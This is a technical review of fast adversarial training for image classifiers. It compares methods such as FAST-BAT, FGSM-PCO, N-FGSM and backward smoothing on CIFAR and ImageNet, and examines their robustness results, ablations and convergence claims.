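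With δ held fixed, the weight gradient is δ, which has no jumps. In this example, the continuous attack step therefore gives a continuous weight update. Differentiating through the attack step brings the jumps back, although FAST-BAT's tiny α₂ keeps them small.

### The results of 2022

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. The PGD test used 50 steps and 10 restarts. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the attack budget for each network was the same in training and testing.

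| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start (FAST-AT) | 82.39% | 45.49% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 21.83% | 12.49% |
| GradAlign | 79.71% | 47.27% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 26.01% | 17.97% |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97% | 44.62% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 24.30% | 15.40% |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97% | 48.83% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 27.69% | 18.79% |
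| Seven-step PGD | 81.43% | 50.63% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 31.11% | 22.99% |

An epoch took 23.1 seconds with FAST-AT, 61.4 with FAST-BAT and 75.3 with GradAlign. Based on the number of passes through the network, four-step PGD training should take only slightly longer than FAST-BAT.

The comparison with seven-step PGD makes FAST-BAT look faster than it probably is. Zhang and colleagues report 121.5 minutes for seven-step PGD and 7.7 for FAST-AT, a ratio of 16. If training time scaled with the number of passes, the ratio would be only 4, and seven-step PGD would take 31 minutes, compared with 20.5 for FAST-BAT. Seven-step PGD also gives better robust accuracy at both budgets.

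FAST-BAT kept its lead over the other fast methods on harder datasets. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.97% on CIFAR-100 and 17.64% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 21.82% and 16.25% for GradAlign. On ImageNet at 2/255, where collapse is less of a problem, its accuracy under PGD was 44.64%, compared with 43.43% for FAST-AT.

Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the gains. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FAST-BAT's accuracy was 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, the same gap as for networks trained with FAST-AT or seven-step PGD. FAST-BAT networks also kept a gradient alignment close to that of networks trained with GradAlign's penalty, which fits the view that local linearity protects against collapse.

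FAST-AT collapses at a budget of 16/255, so its early-stopped checkpoint comes from before the collapse, when the network is only partly trained. The 24-point gap in clean accuracy between FAST-AT and FAST-BAT at this budget is probably due more to how long each method could train than to how each trades accuracy for robustness.

### How much the implicit gradient adds

FAST-BAT differs from FAST-AT in three ways: the attack uses the raw gradient, the update includes an implicit term, and the preferred starting point needs an additional attack gradient. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting point at 16/255:

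| Starting point z | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One PGD step without the sign (default) | 68.16% | 27.69% |
| Uniform noise | 43.42% | 21.25% |
| Random corner of the box | 62.19% | 16.5% |
| One sign step of half the budget | 75.30% | 19.42% |

With uniform noise, FAST-BAT suffered catastrophic overfitting and did no better than FAST-AT, which also starts from uniform noise and reached 44.15% and 21.83%. Replacing the sign and adding the implicit term improved the results only when combined with an additional unsigned step, which makes the attack two steps long.

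Starting with a sign step gave a much less robust network than starting with an unsigned step, but the sign itself may not be the cause. The sign step used only half the budget, and a weaker attack would produce the same pattern of higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

Two-step PGD is therefore the natural baseline, but the version here was weak. It took two steps of ε/2 from random noise. If both gradients have the same signs, and those signs are independent of the noise, this attack misses 25% of the possible increase in the linearised loss, while FAST-AT's single step of 1.25ε misses 14%. At 8/255, this version did slightly worse than FAST-AT under PGD-50, whereas in the *ZeroGrad* comparison two-step PGD did 3.3 points better than FAST-AT and reached 48.4%, close to FAST-BAT's 48.83%. The training schedules differ, but better step sizes might close most of the gap between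 two-step PGD and FAST-BAT.

Varying the second learning rate, α₂, should show what the implicit term does. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation at 16/255, lowering α₂ from 0.025α₁ to 0.0125α₁ raised PGD accuracy from 21.42% to 27.69%, but a further reduction to 0.008α₁ lowered accuracy to 20.53%. They conclude that a suitable α₂ helps prevent catastrophic overfitting.

This ablation may not have varied α₂ alone. Three of its four PGD accuracies are identical, to two decimal places, to those in a separate experiment on λ, which kept α₂/λ fixed at 0.1α₁:

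| 1/λ | Gradient entry that saturates from zero | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500/255 | 0.0320 | 19.02% |
| 1000/255 | 0.0160 | 21.42% |
| 1500/255 | 0.0107 | 23.34% |
| 2500/255 | 0.0064 | 27.69% |
| 3500/255 | 0.0046 | 25.32% |

For the second and third rows, the fixed ratio gives α₂ = 0.0255α₁ and 0.017α₁, almost exactly the values listed in the α₂ ablation. The same runs may therefore appear in both tables, and if so, the attack changed along with the learning rate. The λ experiment also suggests that attack strength matters more than gentleness, since robust accuracy rose as the step became steeper and more like the sign step, and fell only at the steepest setting.

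The implicit term is also very small when the loss is close to linear. If all 3,072 coordinates were inside their limits with gradient entries of 0.0016 at the attacked image, the equivalent penalty would add 0.0004 to the loss. The penalty grows if the gradient is much larger at the attacked image than at the starting point, which can happen when the loss becomes curved. The term could therefore still help at the onset of a collapse. Setting only α₂ to zero would test this directly, but none of the ablations does so.

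Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption of zero curvature. Including the full Hessian in the implicit gradient raised PGD accuracy at 8/255 only from 48.83% to 49.13% and increased training time by about a third. They found similarly small differences with two smooth activation functions. But the Hessian affects only the implicit term, which enters the update at half a percent of its full weight, so even a badly wrong Hessian might have made little difference. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the loss has no curvature. If it had none, FGSM would find the best corner and catastrophic overfitting could not occur.

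### The convergence claim

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient norm falls as 1/√T over T updates. The proof treats the attacked loss as a function L(θ) of the weights, including the response of the perturbation, and makes these assumptions:

- L is smooth.
- The variance of the batch gradient is at most a constant σ² times 1 + ‖∇L‖².
- The squared bias of the batch gradient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

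With a learning rate of 1/√T, the first two assumptions give the usual convergence rate for stochastic gradient descent. If the bias does not shrink, training is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point.

The bias from small batches may be harmless. The attack perturbs each image separately, so the total gradient is an average over images, and a random batch estimates it without bias unless something like batch normalisation links the images. A more serious problem, which larger batches don't fix, is that the proof uses one learning rate for the total gradient, while FAST-BAT drops over 99% of the implicit term at 8/255.

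Smoothness is the weakest assumption, as the kinks in the one-weight example show. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2025) considers inner problems with a strongly convex objective and linear constraints, a class that includes FAST-BAT's. It states that the resulting outer objective is continuous but generally not differentiable. Adding a small random linear term to the inner objective and averaging over that term makes the outer objective differentiable. Its gradient may still not be Lipschitz, because the set of coordinates at their limits changes abruptly.

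For that reason, Khanduri and colleagues prove convergence to a weaker kind of stationary point. Within some distance r of such a point, there are gradients whose weighted average has length at most e. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/(e⁴r) iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. It adds a second source of randomness by evaluating each gradient at a random point between successive weights. In adversarial training experiments, they report results that are better than those of existing bi-level methods and competitive with common baselines.

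### Reusing old perturbations

Other bi-level work keeps the sign and tries to prevent the inner problem from failing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, observe that further FGSM training cannot repair a collapsed network. Their method, FGSM-PCO, stores the adversarial version of every training image from the previous epoch, takes a new sign step from it, and trains on a mixture of the old and new versions.

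The mixture depends on p, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class on the new adversarial image. With the published settings, the formula simplifies to

$$x_{\text{train}}=x_{\text{old}}+2(1-p)\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

If the new attack works well and p is small, the step is nearly 2ε. If the network has learned to resist the attack and p is close to 1, training falls back on the old adversarial image. FGSM-PCO is a sign step with an adaptive length, and it doesn't differentiate through the attack. The published algorithm shows no projection back into the budget. Without one, the stored perturbations could keep growing, so the code presumably includes it. Another loss term is meant to keep the network's predictions consistent across the different versions of the image.

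Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 110 epochs. They compared FGSM-PCO with FGSM-MEP, an earlier method that starts each attack from a perturbation built up over previous epochs. These are the results for the best checkpoints:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 72.95% | 40.40% | 37.67% | 40 |
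| FGSM-MEP | 81.72% | 54.29% | 48.23% | 57 |
| FGSM-PCO | 82.05% | 55.67% | 48.04% | 60 |
| Ten-step PGD | 82.57% | 52.21% | 48.77% | 199 |

FGSM-PCO's advantage is stability. On CIFAR-100 with a large wide residual network, none of its ten runs collapsed, whereas random-start FGSM collapsed in all ten, GradAlign in nine and FGSM-MEP in six. Ten runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 26%. In two other experiments, Wang and colleagues switched to FGSM-PCO after a network had collapsed under another method, and the network recovered its robustness. They acknowledge that the mixing rule may work less well with very many classes, where p is a less reliable guide.

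FGSM-PCO is 3.5 points more accurate than ten-step PGD training under PGD-50 but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between class scores instead of the training loss, reduces FGSM-PCO's accuracy to 47.12%. Much of the apparent gain under PGD therefore comes from images whose training loss is hard to raise but whose predicted class is still easy to change.

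### Giving the attacker a different goal

Robey, Latorre, Cevher and their co-authors trace such discrepancies to the min-max objective itself. An attacker wants a misclassification, but PGD maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is an upper bound on the classification error up to a constant factor. Lowering this bound helps the defender by limiting the error, but an attacker can raise it while the prediction remains correct.

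They give an example with two inputs and three classes. The scores are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), the image is (0, −1), and the first class is correct. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.8, the perturbation (0, 0.8) maximizes cross-entropy, but it gives scores of (0.2, 0, 0), so the classification is still correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), which causes an error, yet its cross-entropy is only 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the failed attack. The failed attack has the higher cross-entropy because it raises the scores of both wrong classes relative to the correct one, while the successful attack raises only one.

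The attacker should therefore maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one:

$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \max_{\delta\in C}\ \big(f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big),$$

where f_j is the score of class j and y is the correct class. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The defender continues to minimise cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. With only two classes the change makes no difference, because cross-entropy rises whenever the wrong class's lead does.

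The resulting attack, BETA, runs a separate multi-step search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, BETA's robust accuracy estimates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, which reached 70.69% for the most robust model. BETA was also about five times as fast. A targeted version of PGD that is already part of AutoAttack did at least as well on every model, so the choice of objective seems to matter more than BETA's optimiser.

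BETA holds the perturbation fixed when updating the weights. Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this, even for a perfect attack, because the perturbation maximises a different function from the one training minimises. The implicit term is still zero if the perturbation stays at a corner of the box, but not in general. Differentiating through the attack would therefore have a clearer purpose in this non-zero-sum game than in FAST-BAT, although Cevher and his co-authors do not try it.

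The main training result is that BETA reduces robust overfitting. With ten-step PGD training of a ResNet-18, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.91% at the best checkpoint to 39.45% at the last. With ten-step BETA training, it fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%. Under APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD, accuracy after PGD training fell much less, from 44.36% to 42.62%, so the size of the benefit depends on the test. The best checkpoints of the two methods were almost equally robust.

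BETA training takes far more computation than PGD training. On CIFAR-10 it attacks each of the nine wrong classes, so ten steps require about 90 attack gradients per image instead of ten. It also has its own discontinuity, because the chosen perturbation jumps when a different wrong class has the largest lead. Cevher and his co-authors describe a variant that trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes, with weights that vary smoothly with each class's lead, but they give no results for it.

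## Smoothing by noise and by changing the loss

Two other approaches keep the sign step. One adds noise, so the sign flips at a different point in each update and the jumps partly average out. The other changes the objective or the network, which can smooth the loss itself as a function of the input or the weights.

### The average of a noisy sign

Suppose that we add a random number u to a gradient entry g before taking its sign. The average result is the probability that g + u is positive minus the probability that it is negative. If u is uniform between −a and a, this gives

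$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{sign}(g+u)=\begin{cases} g/a & \text{if } |g|\le a,\\ \mathrm{sign}(g) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The jump has become a line rising from −1 to 1, with flat sections on either side. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, derive this for networks with low-precision weights, where the zero derivative of the sign causes similar problems. For noise that is symmetric about zero, the slope of the averaged sign at g is twice the noise's probability density at g, so each noise distribution gives a different curve. A bell-shaped density proportional to 1 − tanh²(u/τ) gives tanh(g/τ), which the tanh attack step computes without noise. A triangular density gives two parabolic arcs.

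For the gradient (1, 0.1, 0.01, −0.001) and noise of up to a = 0.01, the average sign step is ε(1, 1, 1, −0.1). FAST-BAT's clipped step has the same form. When it starts from a zero perturbation with ε = 8/255, it equals the average sign step under gradient noise of up to 0.0016.

A training program that draws u once per update always perturbs the image to a corner of the box, so it never uses this average. For a linear loss, the weight gradient averaged over many draws is still continuous, because it depends only on the average perturbation. The linearised loss also rises by the same average amount as under the clipped line, but each perturbation keeps the full length of a sign step. Adding noise to the gradient could therefore provide smoothness without shortening the perturbation, but it would make the weight gradient noisier.

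Each draw still applies a sign function with a zero derivative, so differentiating through it does not give the implicit gradient. The straight-through estimator, which Yang and Aamodt study, avoids this problem by using the sign to compute the loss and the slope of a smooth curve to compute the gradient. They warn that the resulting gradient sometimes points in the wrong direction.

### Noise in the image instead of the gradient

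FGSM with a random start adds its noise η to the image. Nearby, the gradient at the noisy image is approximately g + Hη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The noise in gradient entry i is therefore a sum over all the pixels, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_i=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt3}\,\|H_i\|_2,$$

where H_i is row i of H. At 8/255 this is about 0.018 times the length of the row. A sum of many small terms is roughly normal, so the average sign would again follow an S-shaped curve.

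However, the width of that curve depends on the network. If the loss is linear across the box, H is zero and the noise never changes a sign. For a linear classifier, the average perturbation still jumps by 1.72ε when a weight crosses zero, and the average weight gradient jumps too. A random start smooths the attack most where the loss is strongly curved, which is also where a single step is least reliable.

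The noise also stays in the perturbation after the sign step, changing the perturbation's size and final position. The effects of a random start may therefore not come from smoothing alone.

### N-FGSM

De Jorge and colleagues compare single-step attacks by varying the noise η, the step size α and the clipping in the random-start formula. An early version, R+FGSM, moves every pixel by ε − α in a random direction and then takes a sign step of size α. This keeps it inside the box, but more noise leaves a smaller sign step. Noise can also shorten the step in Wong and colleagues' random start, because clipping removes part of the step whenever the noise already points the same way.

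N-FGSM removes the conflict by treating the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image before the attack begins. The noise can then exceed the budget, by default reaching up to 2ε, and there is no reason to clip the result.

Clipping would weaken this attack considerably. If the noise is independent of the signs, noise of up to 2ε followed by a step of ε moves a pixel by ε on average in the direction of its sign, but clipping the result reduces that average to 0.5ε. The average for Wong and colleagues' version is 0.86ε. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, clipping lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, and did so more as the noise grew.

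They also varied the noise and the step separately. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Largest noise per pixel value | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 44.1% (85.5%) | 47.9% (81.5%) | 0.0% (82.8%) |
| 8/255 | 44.4% (85.0%) | 48.2% (81.6%) | 49.7% (77.3%) |
| 16/255 | 44.4% (84.5%) | 48.1% (80.6%) | 49.8% (76.5%) |

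As long as training is stable, quadrupling the noise hardly changes robust accuracy, while a longer step raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. The noise widens the range of step sizes at which training is stable. Normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation gave almost identical results. This fits the formula for σ_i, in which only the standard deviation of the pixel noise matters, but other explanations would fit too.

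N-FGSM's advantage appears at large budgets. At 16/255, it reached 27.7% accuracy under the same PGD attack, compared with 32.2% for ten-step PGD training and zero for random-start FGSM, which had collapsed. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM reached 19.0%. It did not collapse at 24/255 either, although its clean accuracy was only 40.2%. On a longer training schedule, it avoided catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, and its PGD accuracy fell from 48.5% at the best checkpoint to 36.6% at the last.

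N-FGSM's default settings did not work in every case. A wide residual network needed noise of up to 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and shorter steps on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues used a step of only 4/255. Plain FGSM training was also stable at that step size, so N-FGSM's success there may be due as much to the shorter step as to the noise.

Smoothing the sign is unlikely to explain these results, because N-FGSM also prevented collapses under large ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, and the usual ℓ2 step has no sign function to smooth.

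Smoothing the loss in the input is a better candidate. To second order, noise of up to k per pixel value adds

$$\frac{k^2}{6}\sum_i H_{ii}$$

to the average training loss, with H taken at the attacked image without the noise. Minimising this loss discourages positive curvature there. A network that has a low loss only in a narrow dip around the attacked image would have high curvature in that dip, so the noise makes the dip less profitable. De Jorge and colleagues' plots show a nearly linear loss around images after N-FGSM training and a distorted one after FGSM training. The perturbation itself remains discontinuous, and for a linear classifier it still jumps by the full 2ε.

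Another of their experiments adds randomness after computing the gradient, so it cannot affect the signs. It multiplies each coordinate of the random-start perturbation by a separate random number between 0 and 1, similar to SORA's random step sizes. This also avoided the collapse at every budget they tried. But it halves the average movement, and at a budget of 16/255 the perturbation's typical Euclidean length equals that of an FGSM step of 8.2/255. Plain FGSM collapses at that size and random-start FGSM usually does not, so the shorter perturbation could account for much of the benefit.

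### Backward smoothing

A different account of the random start comes from Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*. They treat it as randomised smoothing, an optimisation technique that replaces a rough function by its average over random shifts of the input. The average

$$\bar\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\,\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)$$

has a Lipschitz gradient even if ℓ has kinks, provided that ℓ is itself Lipschitz. Gradient ascent on a smoother function tolerates longer steps, so a random start should make a single long step safer.

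The theory behind smoothing by noise covers methods that take steps proportional to the gradient and use many noisy gradients, whose errors cancel over time. Single-step training instead takes the sign of one noisy gradient. Adding noise smooths only the average loss as a function of the input. Even with the exact gradient of that average loss, the sign would still jump whenever an entry of the gradient crossed zero.

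Chen and colleagues want more smoothing than noise inside the box can provide. They observe that random points in the box often produce very similar network outputs, so they choose a random change in the output and look for an input that produces it. They combine this with TRADES, a training loss that adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal.

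For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −1 and 1 to each of the network's output scores. The result is a target output.
2. Starting from the clean image, take one attack step that brings the network's output closer to the target.
3. From there, take a second step that increases the KL divergence from the clean prediction.
4. Update the weights on the TRADES loss at the resulting image.

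TRADES has to start its attack away from the clean image anyway. The KL divergence has its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so an attack that started there would not move.

The second attack gradient makes this a two-step method, so two-step training is the fair comparison. These are results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The first three columns of figures are for a ResNet-18 and the last is for a wide residual network:

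| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | Minutes | AutoAttack, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 84.8% | 46.3% | 82 | 43.2% |
| Two-step PGD | 83.2% | 49.9% | 127 | – |
| Single-step TRADES | 83.4% | 47.0% | 126 | 43.8% |
| Two-step TRADES | 83.5% | 48.8% | 164 | 48.2% |
| Backward smoothing | 82.4% | 52.5% | 164 | 51.1% |
| Ten-step TRADES | 82.3% | 52.7% | 482 | 53.1% |

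Backward smoothing scores 2.9 points higher than two-step TRADES under AutoAttack for the same training time. This gain is substantial, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain it because it was measured under AutoAttack. The PGD-100 figure for random-start FGSM is the best of ten runs. Some of those runs failed, which lowered their average to 42.1%.

It is less clear that smoothing causes the gain. Chen and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss during training and found it lower at randomly perturbed images than at clean ones, and lower still at their method's starting points. But their method also changes the direction and variety of the perturbations. A control could take the first step towards a fixed output instead of a random one, which would keep the displacement but remove the randomness.

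### Penalising distance in the inner problem

The methods so far make the loss smoother in the input without guaranteeing anything about the weights. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* obtains a guarantee by replacing the fixed budget with a price on distance. With a quadratic price, the attacker's problem in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) becomes

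$$\max_\delta\ \ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Suppose that the input gradient of ℓ changes at a rate of at most L. The penalty has curvature γ in every direction, so if γ exceeds L, the whole expression curves downwards by at least γ − L everywhere. It then has a single maximum, which moves continuously as the weights change. By the same argument that Kanai and colleagues use for a maximum inside the budget, the outer loss is smooth with constant

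$$L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta x}^2}{\gamma-L}.$$

The perturbation and the loss are therefore both smooth functions of the weights. Training can also hold the perturbation fixed when computing the weight gradient without introducing error, because Danskin's theorem applies to the penalised objective. In the one-weight example with loss θδ, the attacker chooses δ = θ/γ and the penalised loss is θ²/(2γ). Its derivative, θ/γ, equals the weight gradient with δ held fixed.

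The price is a small attack. At the maximum, the input gradient g′ at the attacked image must balance the penalty, so

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{\|g'\|_2}{\gamma}<\frac{\|g'\|_2}{L}.$$

Over this distance, the gradient changes by less than its own length, so the angle between the gradients at the clean and attacked images is always less than 90 degrees. With γ = 2L, it is at most 30 degrees. The guarantee thus holds only for perturbations so small that the gradient cannot reverse between the two images, whereas in a collapsed network the gradients at nearby points can be almost unrelated. A perturbation of length 1.74, the Euclidean length of an FGSM step at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, would require a gradient longer than 1.74L at the attacked image.

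The perturbation also shrinks with the gradient, so images that the model classifies confidently receive very weak attacks. As the paper notes, a large enough penalty corresponds to less robustness, and the method gives up on achieving a prescribed amount. It also defines robustness differently, by limiting the Wasserstein distance (the smallest average change needed to turn one data distribution into another), so the attacker may move some images further than others. Training with this penalty is therefore not a smoother way to solve the usual ℓ∞ problem at 8/255.

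### Smooth activation functions

The penalty can only make the inner problem strongly concave if L is finite, which rules out kinks in the network. ReLU has a kink wherever the input to a unit crosses zero. Softplus removes it:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_b(z)=\frac1b\log\big(1+e^{bz}\big).$$

At z = 0, softplus is (log 2)/b above ReLU and has a curvature of b/4. A larger b brings it closer to ReLU but makes it bend more sharply, and the product of the gap and the curvature is about 0.17 for every b. The tanh attack step has the same trade-off. SiLU, another smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

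*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that ReLU weakens adversarial training because it is not smooth, and replaces it with smooth approximations. According to the paper, smooth activations let the attack find harder examples and give better gradients for the weight update. On ImageNet, the change raised a ResNet-50's robustness from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points, with no additional computation. A larger network, EfficientNet-L1, reached 58.6% robustness and 82.2% clean accuracy, 11.6 and 9.5 points above the previous best defence.

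Those records date from 2020. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) describes a later investigation of training settings that confirmed the advantage of smooth activations over ReLU.

Smooth activations make the loss smooth in the input and the weights when the perturbation is fixed. If the weights and inputs also stay bounded, L_θθ and L_θx are finite in the bounds of Liu and colleagues and of Kanai and colleagues. But smooth activations don't make the adversarial loss smooth in the weights, because the sign of the input gradient still jumps at zero and the worst perturbation can still switch from one local maximum to another.

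### Smoothing the loss for sparse attacks

The stated aim of the work on sparse attacks is to smooth the loss as a function of the weights. An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels an attacker may change, but each of those pixels can take any valid value. A small change in the weights can completely change which pixels the attack selects. So-called smooth convergence methods instead limit how much the loss changes from one epoch to the next.

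Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong ℓ0 attacks, which was allowed to change 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after adversarial training with a 20-step attack and 0.0% with a single-step attack. The networks already used softplus, so smooth activations did not prevent the collapse.

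This failure differs from the one in the ℓ∞ case. SORA's tests on a collapsed ℓ∞ network found vulnerable points along the line between the clean image and the training perturbation. Zhong and colleagues searched the same kind of line for a network trained on 20-pixel attacks, and accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The single step had perturbed the wrong pixels, and changing how far it moved them did not help. GradAlign also ended at 0.0% in this setting, and FAST-BAT reached only 14.1%.

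Their explanation rests on Liu and colleagues' bound on the change in the weight gradient, with one more term:

$$L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4L_\theta ,$$

where L_θ limits how fast each output score changes with the weights, and the other two constants now refer to the scores instead of the loss. The middle term can be much larger for sparse attacks. From the formulas in the paper, two perturbations can be up to 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance under the ℓ0 training budget of 120 pixels (360 colour values). The corresponding figure is 3.5 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 1.0 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

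The last term makes the bound uninformative. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the difference between two weighted averages of the score gradients, and each average has length at most L_θ. Its length is therefore at most 2L_θ, and two such gradients differ by at most 4L_θ for any perturbations. The bound of Liu and colleagues has no such constant and supports the same intuition better, though it is also only an upper bound.

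Measurements give some support to the idea that a rough loss causes the collapse. For a single-pixel ℓ0 attack, switching from a multi-step to a one-step attack changed the weight gradient by 15.8 on average, compared with 0.0007 for an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. But the two figures come from networks that were trained differently, and of these only the ℓ0 networks had collapsed, so the rough loss could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

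Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. The first mixes the adversarial loss with the loss on clean images:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\alpha\max_\delta\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta).$$

With smooth activations, the gradient of the clean loss has no jumps, so the mixture scales every jump by α. They set α to 0.75, which makes the jumps a quarter smaller. The second method replaces the label, which gives one class probability 1, with a soft label that spreads probability over several classes. They prove that this cannot increase their bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights, but it does not change their bound on gradient jumps.

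One source of soft labels is self-adaptive training. Halfway through training, it begins to replace each label t by 0.9t + 0.1p, where p is the network's current prediction. TRADES supplies another, because it uses the clean prediction as the target for the attacked image, and it also includes the clean loss. The ablation combines these methods with a sparse version of N-FGSM's noise. All the figures are robust accuracies for single-step training under sparse-AutoAttack:

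| Training loss | No additions | With noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Mixed with clean loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, attack on cross-entropy | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack on KL divergence | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

These results fit the theory poorly. The mixed loss is the change that reduces gradient jumps, but training with it alone still collapsed. Self-adaptive labels helped far more, although they barely changed the measured curvature. Ordinary label smoothing also produces soft labels, so the theorem covers it equally, but it ended at 0.0%. Noise improved every row even though, according to the paper, it allows the perturbations to lie further apart. With TRADES alone, changing only the attacker's objective raised robust accuracy by 24.4 points,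 which suggests that better adversarial examples matter at least as much as a smoother loss.

The final method, Fast-LS-ℓ0, is the combination that reached 63.0%. It took 50 minutes to train. 20-step TRADES training with the same additions reached 65.5% but took 5 hours and 22 minutes. On CIFAR-100, the gap to the best multi-step result was about three points. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the gap was almost ten points. The better of the two single-step versions reached 67.8%, while 20-step adversarial training with the same labels and noise reached 77.6%.

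## Robustness and cost under one protocol

Scores from different papers on single-step training are hard to compare because each paper uses its own network, schedule and baselines. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements 21 training methods in one code base and trains them all with the same settings. Pan used the benchmark's protocol and training curves in his work on weight drift. Mehouachi and Jabari ran their ℓp step in the benchmark, and their experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of a smoother attack step.

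### The FastAT Benchmark

In the benchmark, Pan and Yao train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a variant of it on Tiny-ImageNet. Each run lasts 100 epochs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with label smoothing and no extra data. They select the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, test it against the attacks PGD, AutoAttack and CR, and average the results over three random seeds.

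The 21 methods include GradAlign, N-FGSM, ZeroGrad and FGSM-PCO. FAST-BAT is missing, so the benchmark provides no evidence on differentiating through the attack. MultiGrad, backward smoothing and two-step PGD are missing too.

Weight averaging affects how to read the scores. Pan and Yao state that they apply it to every method, but they list multi-step PGD training twice, at 50.49% under AutoAttack with averaging and 44.33% without. They claim that good single-step methods match or surpass PGD training. None of their single-step methods reaches 50.49% on CIFAR-10, so the claim holds there only against the lower figure, which is easy to match. Averaging also hides collapses. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% in the benchmark, although all three of Pan's own FGSM runs under this protocol collapsed around epoch 20.

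The protocol also uses PGD-10 to choose the checkpoint, which can favour a network with masked gradients. ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27. If two of its three runs scored about the same, they reached 47% and the third only 3%. By the same calculation, the third run scored 37% under PGD-50 and 88% on clean images.

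The table compares the main methods on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the last column. Three of them appear in this report for the first time. NuAT penalises the nuclear norm of the differences between a batch's clean and attacked outputs, LIET removes label information during training, and FGSM-RS-CS limits how much the loss changes between epochs. Cost is training time relative to plain FGSM, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

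| Training | Attack step | Clean | AutoAttack | Cost | Collapsed runs | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | several sign steps | 82.36% | 50.49% | 3.52 | – | 26.90% |
| PGD, no averaging | several sign steps | 85.35% | 44.33% | 3.48 | – | 21.44% |
| FGSM | sign | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1.00 | 3 of 3 (Pan's runs) | 16.62% |
| FGSM with random start | sign | 77.66% | 43.09% | 0.95 | – | 21.42% |
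| N-FGSM | sign | 78.59% | 47.77% | 0.97 | – | 24.86% |
| GradAlign | sign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 2.81 | – | 25.37% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | sign | 80.54% | 48.64% | 0.91 | – | 26.20% |
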